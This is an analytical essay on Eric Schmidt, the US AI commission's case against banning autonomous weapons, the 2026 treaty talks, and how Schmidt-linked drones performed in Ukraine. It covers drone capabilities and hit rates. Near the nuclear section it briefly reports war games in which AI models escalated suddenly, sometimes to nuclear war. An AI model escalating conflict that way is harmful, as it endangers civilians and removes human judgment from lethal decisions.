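# Eric Schmidt, the US AI Commission and the Case for Racing China in Military AI

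## The commission's case against banning autonomous weapons

Eric Schmidt is an American technology executive who ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He has since written widely on drone warfare and founded a company, now called Perennial Autonomy, whose drones Ukrainian and US forces use. He argues that military AI should be built quickly because a ban on autonomous weapons would fail, the drones work, and competition with China makes speed necessary. These three claims need different kinds of evidence, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the other two. The commission's final report of March 2021 argues that a ban would fail.

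Congress created the commission in 2018 and asked it how the United States should advance AI to meet its security and defence needs. It had 15 members, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as vice chair. Four commissioners held senior posts at Oracle, Microsoft and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, all of which sold computing services to the government. Others included two former federal officials and people from In-Q-Tel (an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies), a venture capital firm, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, research institutes and universities.

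An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. An AI-enabled weapon uses AI for some function, such as recognising targets, and may or may not be autonomous. For example, a drone is AI-enabled but not autonomous if its software uses AI to highlight tanks on a screen for a pilot, who decides whether to fire. Some older homing weapons are arguably autonomous but contain no AI. Both kinds of weapon fall under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm.

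### Four judgments

In Chapter 4 of the final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners did not support a global ban on autonomous weapons. They judged that such weapons can comply with humanitarian law if they are well designed and well tested and a human commander or operator authorises their use. They also judged that existing Pentagon procedures can ensure American weapons meet that standard, and found little evidence that US competitors have procedures as rigorous.

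The commission's legal judgment relies on the claim that human error in identifying targets is the leading cause of inadvertent engagements. The commissioners cited a study of the war in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties to such errors. Better recognition software could clearly reduce that number even if a person still approved every strike, so the Afghan figure is a good argument for AI-enabled weapons but a weak one for autonomous weapons. The commissioners left judgments of proportionality, the moral weighing of military gain against civilian harm, to a human commander. They also held that a person can and should be accountable for a weapon's development, testing, use and behaviour.

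The commissioners' confidence in the Pentagon rested largely on Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires that every such weapon allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." Senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before fielding. Outsiders can't easily tell how these safeguards work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss any specific weapon in connection with the review process.

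The commission complained that the Russian and Chinese equivalents of the US processes "are secret, if they exist at all". The United States is more open, but by a smaller margin than this implies, since it publishes its rules but keeps quiet about how it applies them. The commissioners' other evidence was thin. They pointed to Russia's use of poorly performing ground robots in Syria and to Chinese exports of armed drones, including the Blowfish A3, which its manufacturer advertises as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. The advertisement is weak evidence of what the drone can do, and even weaker evidence of how the Chinese army would use such a weapon.

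### Human control in a city and at sea

Arguments about autonomous weapons often concern whether a person is "in the loop", authorising each strike, or "on the loop", supervising with the power to intervene. The commission adopted neither as a general rule. Under its approach, a person first authorises an engagement against "a target or group of targets". The weapon may then complete later steps in the attack by itself, and the person remains accountable for the result. How many steps it may complete depends on the uncertainty of its behaviour, the gravity of the threat and the time available to act. Where feasible and necessary, designers should build in checkpoints where the weapon cannot continue until a person has reviewed its status and authorised its next actions.

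The commissioners illustrated this by comparing a weapon operating in a city with the same weapon operating underwater for the same number of hours. A city street that was empty when the commander gave the order may hold a queue of people ten minutes later. The commander's assessment of the risk to civilians soon becomes outdated, so the weapon needs a new authorisation often. Underwater there are few civilians and much less changes, so a single authorisation can stand for longer.

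It follows, in the commissioners' view, that a rule requiring explicit approval of every step would be "neither realistic nor desirable". They warned that such a rule might push commanders towards unguided weapons, which could do more collateral damage. That could happen, but they offered no case of it. (Schmidt has since put more weight on the disadvantage a side may suffer when it keeps tighter control than its enemy.)

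The commissioners' phrase "group of targets" could mean four tanks that the commander has seen on a screen, which would make the authorisation close to an ordinary order to fire. It could also mean any vehicle of a certain description that enters a district before nightfall. In that case the commander has approved a category, and the machine will pick the individual targets.

### Three reasons against a treaty

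The commissioners rejected a very broad treaty, one that would prohibit "AI-enabled and autonomous weapon systems". The International Committee of the Red Cross wants new international limits but does not ask for such a broad ban. Its representatives, replying to the commission in Just Security in March 2021, stressed that none of their proposed limits would stop armies from using AI to support human decisions. The commission's three reasons therefore also need to be tested against narrower rules.

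The commission opposed a ban partly on the grounds that autonomous weapons are hard to define. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and by 2021 had not agreed on a definition. The commissioners doubted that any wording could be clear enough for a treaty without constraining existing American capabilities. By their count, US weapons have had autonomous functions for more than eight decades. Yet the Pentagon has had a working definition since 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the directive issued that year described weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The Red Cross representatives in Just Security observed that their understanding of the term is much the same as the US government's.

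The best reply on the commission's behalf is that a defence ministry can work with a loose definition because its own officials settle the hard cases, whereas hostile treaty parties will exploit every gap. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still describes a debate with no agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for a new definition that would count the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Some of the difficulty comes from states' interests rather than language, since a state that wants to keep a weapon will object to any definition that covers it.

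Checking that states are keeping to an agreement is a harder problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but autonomy is largely a matter of software, and an update can add it to a drone without changing how the drone looks. The commission saw no feasible technical way for states to show one another whether a particular weapon is autonomous. Inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and states would probably refuse because sharing the code would expose their systems to attack.

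That is a strong argument against checking what a weapon *can* do, but a weaker one against checking what it *did*. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states record evidence of the human decision behind each attack. Each state would give an international body a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. If another state later alleged a violation, inspectors could demand that one record and compare it with the code, while everything else stayed secret.

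The commissioners recommended research on weapons that produce authenticatable records of their operation, which inspectors could spot-check when they suspected cheating. They therefore seem to have regarded verification as unsolved but not impossible. Records would still leave a large gap, because a state could keep accurate logs for years while building an autonomous mode into the same drones, then switch it on in the first hour of a war. A record of approval would also show only that somebody pressed a button, not that they had thought about the decision.

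The commission also predicted that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mainly put pressure on countries that abide by international law. It feared a split among allies too, since forces bound by a ban might struggle to operate alongside American forces that were not. It noted that as of March 2021 no ally with a mutual defence agreement had expressed support for a ban. Allied opinion has shifted somewhat since. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Belgium, a NATO member, was one of seven states that proposed negotiations in November 2026 on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

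### Five recommendations and an unverifiable pledge

The commissioners did not reject arms control as such. They left room for other agreements to reduce risk, and for regulation of specific technologies "when such an agreement could be verifiable". They also made five recommendations:

- The United States should state publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same.
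- It should discuss AI and crisis stability with both countries. Possible results included an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, on the model of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and "automated escalation tripwires" to stop machines from escalating a conflict without human intervention.
- It should develop standards with allies for the design, testing and use of these weapons.
- It should pursue technical means of verifying future agreements.
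- It should fund research on preventing proliferation, such as features that lock out unauthorised users. The commissioners recalled that Washington shared comparable locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

The commission counted the difficulty of verification heavily against a treaty on autonomous weapons, which seems inconsistent with its nuclear recommendation. It admitted that nobody could verify a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch, but held that such pledges "could still be stabilizing". China's president, Xi Jinping, joined President Biden in a statement in November 2024 that humans should keep that control.

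The commissioners called the nuclear case a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but they described what game theorists call an assurance game. They argued that a country confident of others' restraint would have *less* reason to automate its own launch system. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to cheat alone, then for both to hold back, then for both to cheat, and last to hold back alone. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so trust doesn't help. In an assurance game, each side most prefers mutual restraint and cheats only out of fear. A promise that nobody can check may do some good in such a game, because neither side wants to break it.

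Nuclear launch is plausibly such a game. A government gains little by letting software fire its missiles unless it fears losing them in a surprise attack, and it risks being destroyed because of a false alarm. But a faster and more accurate battlefield weapon helps its owner whether or not the enemy has one, so each side is tempted to cheat even when trust is high. A treaty banning autonomous weapons would also have taken weapons away, whereas the nuclear pledge only restated American policy.

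But a hidden breach of the nuclear pledge could be catastrophic, and inspection normally matters more when cheating would do more harm. The commissioners conceded in an endnote that some leaders might automate nuclear launches because they trust machines more than people, and that a political agreement would probably not address this.

If incentives explain whether states keep arms agreements, however, then the inability to verify a treaty is no longer an independent reason to reject it. Verification matters when states want to cheat, so the argument depends mostly on the prediction that Russia and China would act in bad faith. The commissioners also did not hold their other proposals to the same test. Their escalation tripwires would be part of the same secret code that inspectors cannot read. Anyone willing to accept tripwires without verification should at least consider an unverified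 political pledge against, for example, autonomous weapons that target people in cities. Ruling out such a pledge would require showing that states want those weapons badly enough to break their word.

### Civilians, law and the threshold for war

The Red Cross representatives in Just Security agreed with the commission that autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation, but argued that it had neglected how the same unpredictability affects civilians. They reasoned that the user of an autonomous weapon, by definition, does not choose a specific target, and so does not know exactly where or when the strike will fall, or who will die. The law requires people to judge each attack in its context. That is hard without those facts, and harder when even the developers cannot explain how machine-learning software picks its targets. The representatives called for strict limits on the types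 of autonomous weapon and the situations in which armies use them, for human supervisors who can switch a weapon off, and possibly for ruling out weapons that target people directly.

A defender of the commission can answer that gunners have never known exactly whom a shell will hit, and that the commissioners had already asked for more frequent authorisation in cities. The comparison with artillery is limited, because a shell lands within seconds near the point at which someone aimed it, while a drone that loiters for hours can strike in circumstances its user never considered. The two sides hold similar views on control in populated places, but they disagree about whether a national policy is enough. The commission's three reasons are also weaker against the narrower rules. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still be hard to verify, but it would allow most defences against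 missiles, vehicles and drones.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who has campaigned against these weapons for years, disputes the legal judgment on which the commission's case rests. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he argued that machines cannot apply the principle of distinction. He said that their sensors were inadequate, that the law contained no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and that machines lacked the common sense to read a situation. Progress in computer vision has since weakened part of this argument, but the rest has held up better. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands becomes a protected person within a second, and recognising that means understanding a gesture as well as a shape. The commission answers that a human has already made the legal judgment, but that holds only if the facts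 have not changed since.

Another worry, which AI and robotics researchers raised in a 2015 open letter, is that replacing soldiers with machines lowers the threshold for going to battle. But cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones do the same, and few people propose to ban them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, has made an argument more specific to autonomy. A few months after the commission reported, he and three co-authors argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned* (2021) that such weapons can kill on a mass scale because they don't each need a human operator. If that is right, the gap in stakes between nuclear weapons and cheap drones is narrower than the commission assumed. The commissioners did worry about makeshift weapons built from commercial parts, and thought regulation would struggle to control them. A treaty probably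 wouldn't stop a terrorist from building such weapons in a workshop, but it might stop arms manufacturers from producing them by the hundred thousand.

### The treaty talks and Directive 3000.09 in late 2026

At the CCW's seventh review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority of members backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Magnus Løvold (2026) recounts the drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for an advocacy group that favours a treaty. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, it still contained "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by 3.30 a.m.

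States agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. ABC News reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The outcome vindicates the commission in one respect, because a global ban is no closer. But by Løvold's account, the fight that week was about whether to negotiate at all and whether the result would bind anyone, and much less about definitions or inspections. The United States also helped to weaken the text, so supporters of its policy can't treat the deadlock as independent proof that a treaty is impractical. Russia's behaviour doesn't fit well with the prediction of empty commitments either. A government that planned to sign and then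 cheat would have had little reason to spend a night resisting the word "negotiate", although it may have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of being caught.

American policy on autonomous weapons is unsettled. The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 but kept its main requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says these include adequate training and controls that trained operators can readily understand. According to CSIS, President Trump ordered another update on June 5, 2026, to be completed within 90 days and followed by annual reviews. That month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision, particularly one that shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.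 Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reported on an internal memo that set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan.

Congress may write some of the rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. It would also codify the directive's review process, require means of intervention and termination, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. It would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, much as the commission had urged. The draft also tries to clarify the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never been clearly defined. It would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking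 that these weapons work against adaptive enemies, though the Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version defers more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association thought final passage uncertain.

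## What Schmidt has written about drone warfare

The commission based its arguments on law and treaty design, whereas Schmidt's later writing draws mostly on what he has seen in Ukraine, which he has visited regularly since September 2022. Ukrainian units hosted him at the front, as Schmidt and Roper (2023) described in *Time*, and commanders have told him about their tactics and monthly spending. He also sells drones to the Ukrainian army. DroneXL (2024) reported his remark that the war had turned him into a "licensed arms dealer", and The Insider's *General AI* (2026) counts his company among the key players in the spread of AI along the Ukrainian front. His articles disclose an interest, though the notes in *Foreign Affairs* and the *Financial Times* call him an investor rather than a founder.

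Schmidt is a useful source on what front-line units do and on how his own expectations turned out. He is most believable when he reports things that are bad for his business, for example that most small attack drones miss. He is a much weaker source for totals that no visitor could count, such as the share of casualties that drones cause, and for forecasts that would enlarge his market if armies believed them.

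### From a $400 drone to an empty front line

In July 2023, when artillery still dominated the war in Ukraine, Schmidt wrote in *The Future of War Seen on the Battlefields of Ukraine* that Russian guns were firing 50,000 rounds a day, about ten times as many as Ukraine's. He admitted he had been "completely wrong" about which drones would matter. He had expected sophisticated aircraft, and later simple bombers, but soldiers preferred a $400 first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot wearing goggles flies into the target. He cited an estimate that Ukraine was losing 5,000 to 10,000 drones a month, and described how Russian jamming made most drones useless. But he thought the new FPV drones had largely avoided jamming by hopping between radio frequencies.

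That optimism had gone by 2026, when jamming was central to his case for autonomy. He set out the case most fully in Nathan Gardels's *AI & Drones*, an interview in *Noema* magazine, starting from what he calls "precision mass". Armies once chose between a lot of inaccurate fire and a few expensive guided weapons, but cheap drones and sensors now give them both numbers and accuracy. Anything that moves near the front can therefore be hit, so armies pull their people back. Charter 97 (2026) quoted a *Financial Times* article in which he said Ukraine planned to move even its drone pilots further away that year. A distant pilot needs a radio link, and jamming will cut it. The drone then "either becomes useless or finishes the engagement on its own", and Schmidt expects every serious military to choose the second.

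What he has seen supports the early steps well. The Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025) records a May 2025 talk in which he said that a soldier who sees a drone overhead has about three minutes to live. He added that vehicles near the front dash in and out during a ten-minute window at dawn or dusk, when daylight cameras and thermal cameras both work poorly.

The last step is weaker, partly because of his own reporting. *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (2025), which Schmidt wrote with Greg Grant for *Foreign Affairs*, describes a war in which both sides were still constantly changing their equipment. One result was a drone that trails up to 25 miles of fibre-optic cable, which Schmidt and Grant called slow but impervious to jamming. In the *Financial Times* article, also quoted in *Eric Schmidt on the future of warfare* (2026), Schmidt even predicted "unblockable satellite communications".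 If he is right, the link won't be cut and the case for autonomy loses its main premise. But he may well be wrong, and cables have limits too. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, reports that countermeasures to fibre-optic drones are already in development. Some systems on both sides now fall back on onboard programming when they lose contact.

"Finishes the engagement" can also mean two different things. In one case, the pilot has picked out a target, such as a tank, before the link fails, and software steers the drone over the last stretch. Schmidt and Grant reported that this kind of guidance already works under jamming. In the other case, the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, and the drone has to find one itself. Schmidt and Grant called the future of fully autonomous drones unclear and wrote that algorithms are bad at spotting scattered infantry, especially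 in forests. By then, more than 75% of Ukrainian drones were aimed at infantry.

Schmidt was blunter in the Milken talk. He had advised building drones that use AI to find and hit a target, on the theory that this would be good enough. "It isn't," he said, because people want to see what they are doing, targets move and the targeting isn't perfect. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* similarly describes full autonomy as an aspiration and human oversight as still critical in decisions to engage. There is therefore much better evidence for software that completes a human's attack than for software that chooses whom to attack.

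### His numbers

Schmidt told Gardels, without naming a source, that Ukrainian drone units caused 96% of Russian casualties in March 2026. In August 2025 he and Grant had put the share at 80%. A further rise is plausible, but the exact figure may be unreliable. Ukraine runs a points system that requires proof of each kill, as Schmidt explained in the Milken talk, and drones can record that proof with their own cameras, which shells and mines lack. If the 96% comes from such records, it probably overstates the drones' share. It is also unclear who gets the credit when a drone spots a target for the artillery. It is safer to conclude that drones caused most Russian casualties. Even if the 96% is accurate, it is little evidence about autonomy, since human pilots still fly most of these drones.

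He also told Gardels that armies can now field huge numbers of weapons that "each hit exactly what they aim at". But he and Grant had estimated that an average unit's FPV drones succeed no more than 10% of the time. At that rate, a unit needs at least ten drones for each hit, or $5,000 worth at $500 apiece. In *America Isn’t Ready for the Wars of the Future* (2024), Schmidt and Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, likewise wrote that a team of ten drones could immobilise a $10 million tank. The economic argument for drones therefore holds even at a low hit rate, because ten drones cost far less than the tank.

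The argument that drones make war cleaner holds up less well, because the other nine drones also carry explosives. Schmidt reported that trained operators caused minimal collateral damage in the engagements he had seen, and he is surely right that sending one drone through a window is better than shelling the whole block. But he and Milley had cited civilian casualties in Gaza and Ukraine as a reason to doubt that wars are becoming less deadly overall.

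On defence, Schmidt asked Gardels to suppose that 97% of Iranian drones and missiles were intercepted over the Strait of Hormuz. That would let through 30 of every 1,000. He argued that a few hits on a tanker or an oil terminal would be enough to raise insurance premiums and divert shipping. The 97% is not a measured rate, but his point holds. If each drone independently has a 3% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* drones does so is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which passes 50% at 23 drones and reaches 95% at 100. For an even chance of stopping all 1,000, the defenders would need an interception rate of about 99.93%.

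Schmidt also compares Russia's goal of making 1,000 Shahed one-way attack drones a day with the 600 Patriot interceptors Lockheed Martin made in a year. At one interceptor per drone, a year's Patriots would last less than 15 hours. But this compares a goal with actual output. In August 2025 Schmidt and Grant put Russian capacity at 5,000 Shaheds a month, about a sixth of that goal. Ukraine also needs its Patriots mainly for ballistic missiles, and has turned to cheap interceptor drones against the Shaheds. The comparison is a strong argument for buying such interceptors, which Schmidt's company sells, but it has no bearing on whether a machine should choose human targets.

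Some of his figures are unreliable. In May 2025 he said that Ukraine's goal for the year was 10 million drones, but three months later he and Grant wrote of a plan for just over four million. They also wrote that Ukraine had struck Russian airbases 5,000 miles from Kyiv, which is further than any point in Russia. They presumably meant kilometres.

His judgments of who is ahead also go out of date quickly. In *Ukraine Is Losing the Drone War*, Schmidt warned in the winter of 2023–24 that Kyiv had to close an innovation gap. In May 2025 he thought Russia was not winning and Ukraine was not losing. In early September 2026 he wrote in the *Washington Post* that he had come back from Ukraine more alarmed than at any time since the war began, according to Legalov's *Russia Is Developing*, a report from Radio Free Europe's Russian service. He puts the innovation cycle in this war at three to six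 weeks, so even an accurate report from him may soon be out of date.

### From "meaningful human control" to supervision

In December 2024 Schmidt told the American broadcaster PBS that people should stay well behind the front while AI networked and controlled the weapons ahead of them. He wanted this done with "meaningful human control", according to Moomoo. In 2026 he told Gardels that humans would be "on the loop", supervising but not necessarily authorising each shot. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition and a supervisor who can switch the weapons off might qualify. But he had gone from stating a condition that armies ought to meet to mostly predicting what they will do.

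Schmidt's departure from the commission is smaller than it looks, because the commissioners had already rejected human approval of every step. But they wanted more frequent authorisation in cities, and a jammed drone can't receive a new one. By the commission's reasoning, a drone that loses contact over a busy street should abandon its mission once the commander's information about that street is out of date, whereas Schmidt expects serious militaries to let the drone complete it.

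Jamming is also a problem for keeping a human on the loop, because a supervisor needs a link to see what the drone is doing and to stop it. Once jamming cuts that link, the only human control left is through the instructions the drone was given before launch, such as the area it may search, the kinds of target it may hit and when it must give up. Schmidt said nothing to Gardels about such limits, though they matter most under jamming, which he thinks will drive autonomy.

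### The asymmetry of restraint

Schmidt also expects autonomy because of what he calls the "asymmetry of restraint". If one side's drones wait for a person to approve every shot and the enemy's don't, the more cautious side risks defeat and the deaths of its soldiers. He doubts that democracies can keep requiring that approval for long. He calls this a warning, and he told the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 that he was not "in any way endorsing" algorithmic warfare, as The Sociable reported.

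Whether the pressure is as strong as he thinks depends on how much an army gains by dropping human approval. The gain could be large against a wave of incoming drones, since seconds count and the targets are machines. It could be negative for now against infantry, because software that can't reliably pick out scattered soldiers will waste drones and may hit its own side. Any gain might also be brief. Schmidt said in 2025 that Russia adopts a Ukrainian innovation within six weeks, which supports his view that each side will match the other but also means that an army gains little by going first. He is careful to refer to the side *perceived* to have the advantage. An army could drop human approval because it believed an exaggerated account of what the enemy's drones can do, and arms makers help shape such beliefs.

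Schmidt had been more willing to accept unequal restraint in 2024, when he and Milley wrote that the United States should keep its military AI under strict controls and human command even if China would not cooperate. They recommended that Washington and its partners use economic restrictions to limit access to the technology for states that refused to adopt similar procedures. That advice is hard to reconcile with a forecast that democracies can't stay restrained for long, unless "human command" can mean only supervision.

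His historical example is poison gas in the First World War. He said everyone had agreed beforehand never to use it, and once one side did, the other could not resist. This is broadly right, though not everyone had agreed. After the Hague conference of 1899, most of the major powers promised not to fire shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas, but the United States declined. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain responded with gas at Loos that September.

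The later history of gas is less discouraging. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited its use in war but provided for no inspections. The main armies in Europe still did not use it against one another on the battlefield in the Second World War, although they held large stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans possession and provides for inspections. Italy, Japan, Iraq and Syria have all used chemical weapons since 1925, mostly against people who could not retaliate with them.

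The precedent of poison gas supports Schmidt on how restraint can collapse during a war, but it also shows that states can rebuild it afterwards. Autonomy may be harder to restrain. Generals gave up little by renouncing gas, which was a disappointing weapon once soldiers had masks. Gas also leaves traces in its victims, whereas investigators can't tell from a crater whether a person approved the strike.

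### The nuclear exception

Schmidt would keep humans in the loop for nuclear weapons. He told Gardels that a mistake there could end civilisation, and the case for speed is at its weakest. He worries less about a malfunction than about a machine that works as designed on bad data. His example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds, and reported a malfunction instead of passing on the alert. Schmidt said that passing it on would almost certainly have led to a retaliatory launch. That is speculative, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch. He and Milley had also pointed to war games in which AI models tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes to nuclear war.

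The Petrov story is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's claim to Gardels that supervising autonomous drones is just an algorithmic form of the delegation armies have always practised. Petrov prevented a possible disaster because a subordinate can doubt whether to follow the rules. A drone that has lost contact has no such doubts, and nobody can step in at that moment to question its instructions.

Schmidt acknowledges that the nuclear exception may weaken. Deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, and AI may get better at finding the submarines and mobile launchers that make this possible. A government that expected to lose them would have a reason to launch quickly, which would strengthen the case for speed that he now considers weak. He adds that the data centres used to train AI might become targets.

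Schmidt wants the United States, China and Russia to discuss these dangers now, much as the Cold War powers negotiated limits on nuclear tests and delivery systems. In *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, Gardels recalls that Schmidt and Henry Kissinger went to Beijing in 2023 to press Xi Jinping for an agreement with Washington on AI in nuclear decisions. The three-power talks Schmidt proposed to Gardels concern nuclear deterrence. He suggested no equivalent for conventional drones, where he expects restraint to fail first. He and Milley had, however, supported broader US-Chinese talks, which might at first produce only a shared vocabulary for AI in war.

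## How Schmidt's drones have performed in Ukraine and the Middle East

Thousands of Schmidt's drones have gone to two wars, so there is evidence beyond his own writing. But nearly all the figures come from the company, from armies that bought the drones, or from Ukrainians who work with them. Many also count successes without giving the number of attempts. Shooting down 4,000 Shaheds would be excellent with 5,000 launches and mediocre with 40,000, and the number of launches is rarely public.

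### From White Stork to Perennial Autonomy

Schmidt founded the company in 2023 as White Stork. UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt is Secretly Testing AI Military Drones*, which reprints a 2024 Forbes report, describes a secretive firm that hired engineers from Apple, SpaceX and Google and tested prototypes with Ukraine's defence ministry. Its staff included Will Roper, who co-wrote the 2023 *Time* article about the Ukrainian front with Schmidt. Soon after Forbes revealed the venture in January 2024, Schmidt renamed it Project Eagle.

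Linked companies included Swift Beat, Merops and Volya Robotics. Of these, only Volya, registered in Estonia, listed Schmidt as an owner. The Insider gives Perennial Autonomy's earlier name as Swift Beat, while the US Army article *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO's Eastern Flank* (Hepburn, 2026) gives it as Project Eagle. This confusion over companies and names makes it hard for outsiders to add up orders and deliveries.

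Swift Beat made its largest promise in July 2025, when Schmidt, its chief executive, signed a memorandum with Ukraine's defence minister. The President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025) mentions hundreds of thousands of drones that year and more in 2026, supplied at cost and with priority for Ukraine. In the President of Ukraine's *Memorandum Between Ukraine and the U.S. Company Swift Beat, LLC* (2025), Volodymyr Zelenskyy called the agreement "a very serious contract" and said that interceptors were the main component.

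It is unclear how many of these drones arrived. The usage figures published since are in the thousands and cover only some of the company's models. A much larger delivery is possible, but these figures are not evidence of one. In September 2026 the company gave Ukraine 250 interceptors and five ground stations. According to Militarnyi's *Dronefall* (2026), this was the largest contribution to a national fundraising campaign for drone defences.

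### What the software does and what the crew decides

Merops is a system for shooting down drones. It consists of a ground control station, a pneumatic launcher and the Surveyor, a fixed-wing interceptor that flies at up to 282 km/h and has a range of 5 to 20 km. Radar helps the crew find an incoming drone, and the Surveyor's own sensors track it during the approach. The interceptor then rams the target or detonates a warhead of about 2 kg. If it misses, it can land by parachute and fly again.

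Altman (2026), in *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds*, quotes a Ukrainian defence marketplace that says Surveyors can fly autonomously or under remote control. The company has not disclosed full specifications, so it's unclear how much of a typical interception the software handles or whether a person confirms each target. The marketplace also considers the Surveyor fast enough to stop Russia's jet-powered Geran-3, which can exceed 300 km/h. The Surveyor couldn't catch a Geran-3 from behind at that speed, so the crew would have to launch it head-on or across the Geran-3's path.

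When LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, visited crews learning to use Merops, the maker's secrecy rules also prevented the reporters from photographing the drone up close or showing how it launches. Press photographers had already taken pictures of soldiers launching Surveyors in Poland the previous November. Oleksandr, who runs an anti-Shahed project at the Dignitas foundation, told LB.ua that some manufacturers had asked for help testing interceptors that couldn't fly properly, but he cited Merops as a good example. He has seen competing products, which gives his praise some credibility, but his foundation works with Merops on the maker's terms.

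The Bumblebee is a quadcopter that attacks targets on the ground and can also be used against other drones. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one strike. A surveillance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses at the edge of Borysivka, an occupied village near the Russian border. Jammers had already stopped two ordinary attack drones. A pilot called Lipa flew a Bumblebee towards the site while his navigator compared its camera image with a digital map. They agreed on a building, and Lipa locked the drone onto it and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its radio link on the way down but kept adjusting its own course and speed, and exploded against an outside wall.

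Two people chose the target, and the software carried out the last part of the attack. Nobody knew whether the explosion had hurt any Russians. Lipa considered the strike a success anyway, because the enemy team would now have to move.

This kind of software follows an image without identifying what it shows. The New York Times also watched a field test of Underdog, a guidance module that another company, NORDA Dynamics, sells for attack drones. The pilot placed a cursor over a moving car and let go of the controls, and the drone chased the car across open farmland in daylight. When he turned the drone around, the cursor briefly marked the van he was sitting in as a target it could lock onto.

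The Bumblebee's target-recognition software highlights soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and other drones before the pilot notices them, according to a sales pamphlet quoted by DroneXL (2026). The pilot still decides what to attack, but a tired pilot with a few seconds to choose may simply accept what the software has highlighted. The pamphlet's description doesn't show how often the highlighting is wrong.

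Much less is public about the Hornet, a midrange strike drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply lines. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, cites an unnamed source's estimate of a 100 km range, a 5 kg warhead and a price below €5,000. TechRadar's *Ex-Google CEO is key to Ukraine's most formidable drone weapon to date* gives a similar price and payload but a range of 200 km. The many pictures of the Hornet online don't show which decisions its software makes by itself. Those decisions matter more for the Hornet than for the Bumblebee, because when a crew attacks a road 100 km away, it is more likely to lose contact with the drone, and the scene is more likely to change before the drone arrives.

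### Hit rates and the "90%" figure

In the summer of 2025 Militarnyi's *9 out of 10 Shaheds Shot Down in Ukraine Attributed to Interceptors* credited Schmidt's drones with 90% of all the Shaheds that Ukraine shot down. But the passage it quoted from the newspaper *Ekonomichna Pravda* credited them with around 90% of the Shaheds "shot down by drones", a much smaller group. If, for example, Ukraine shot down 1,000 Shaheds, 100 of them with interceptor drones, Schmidt's drones would have shot down about 90, or 9% of the total.

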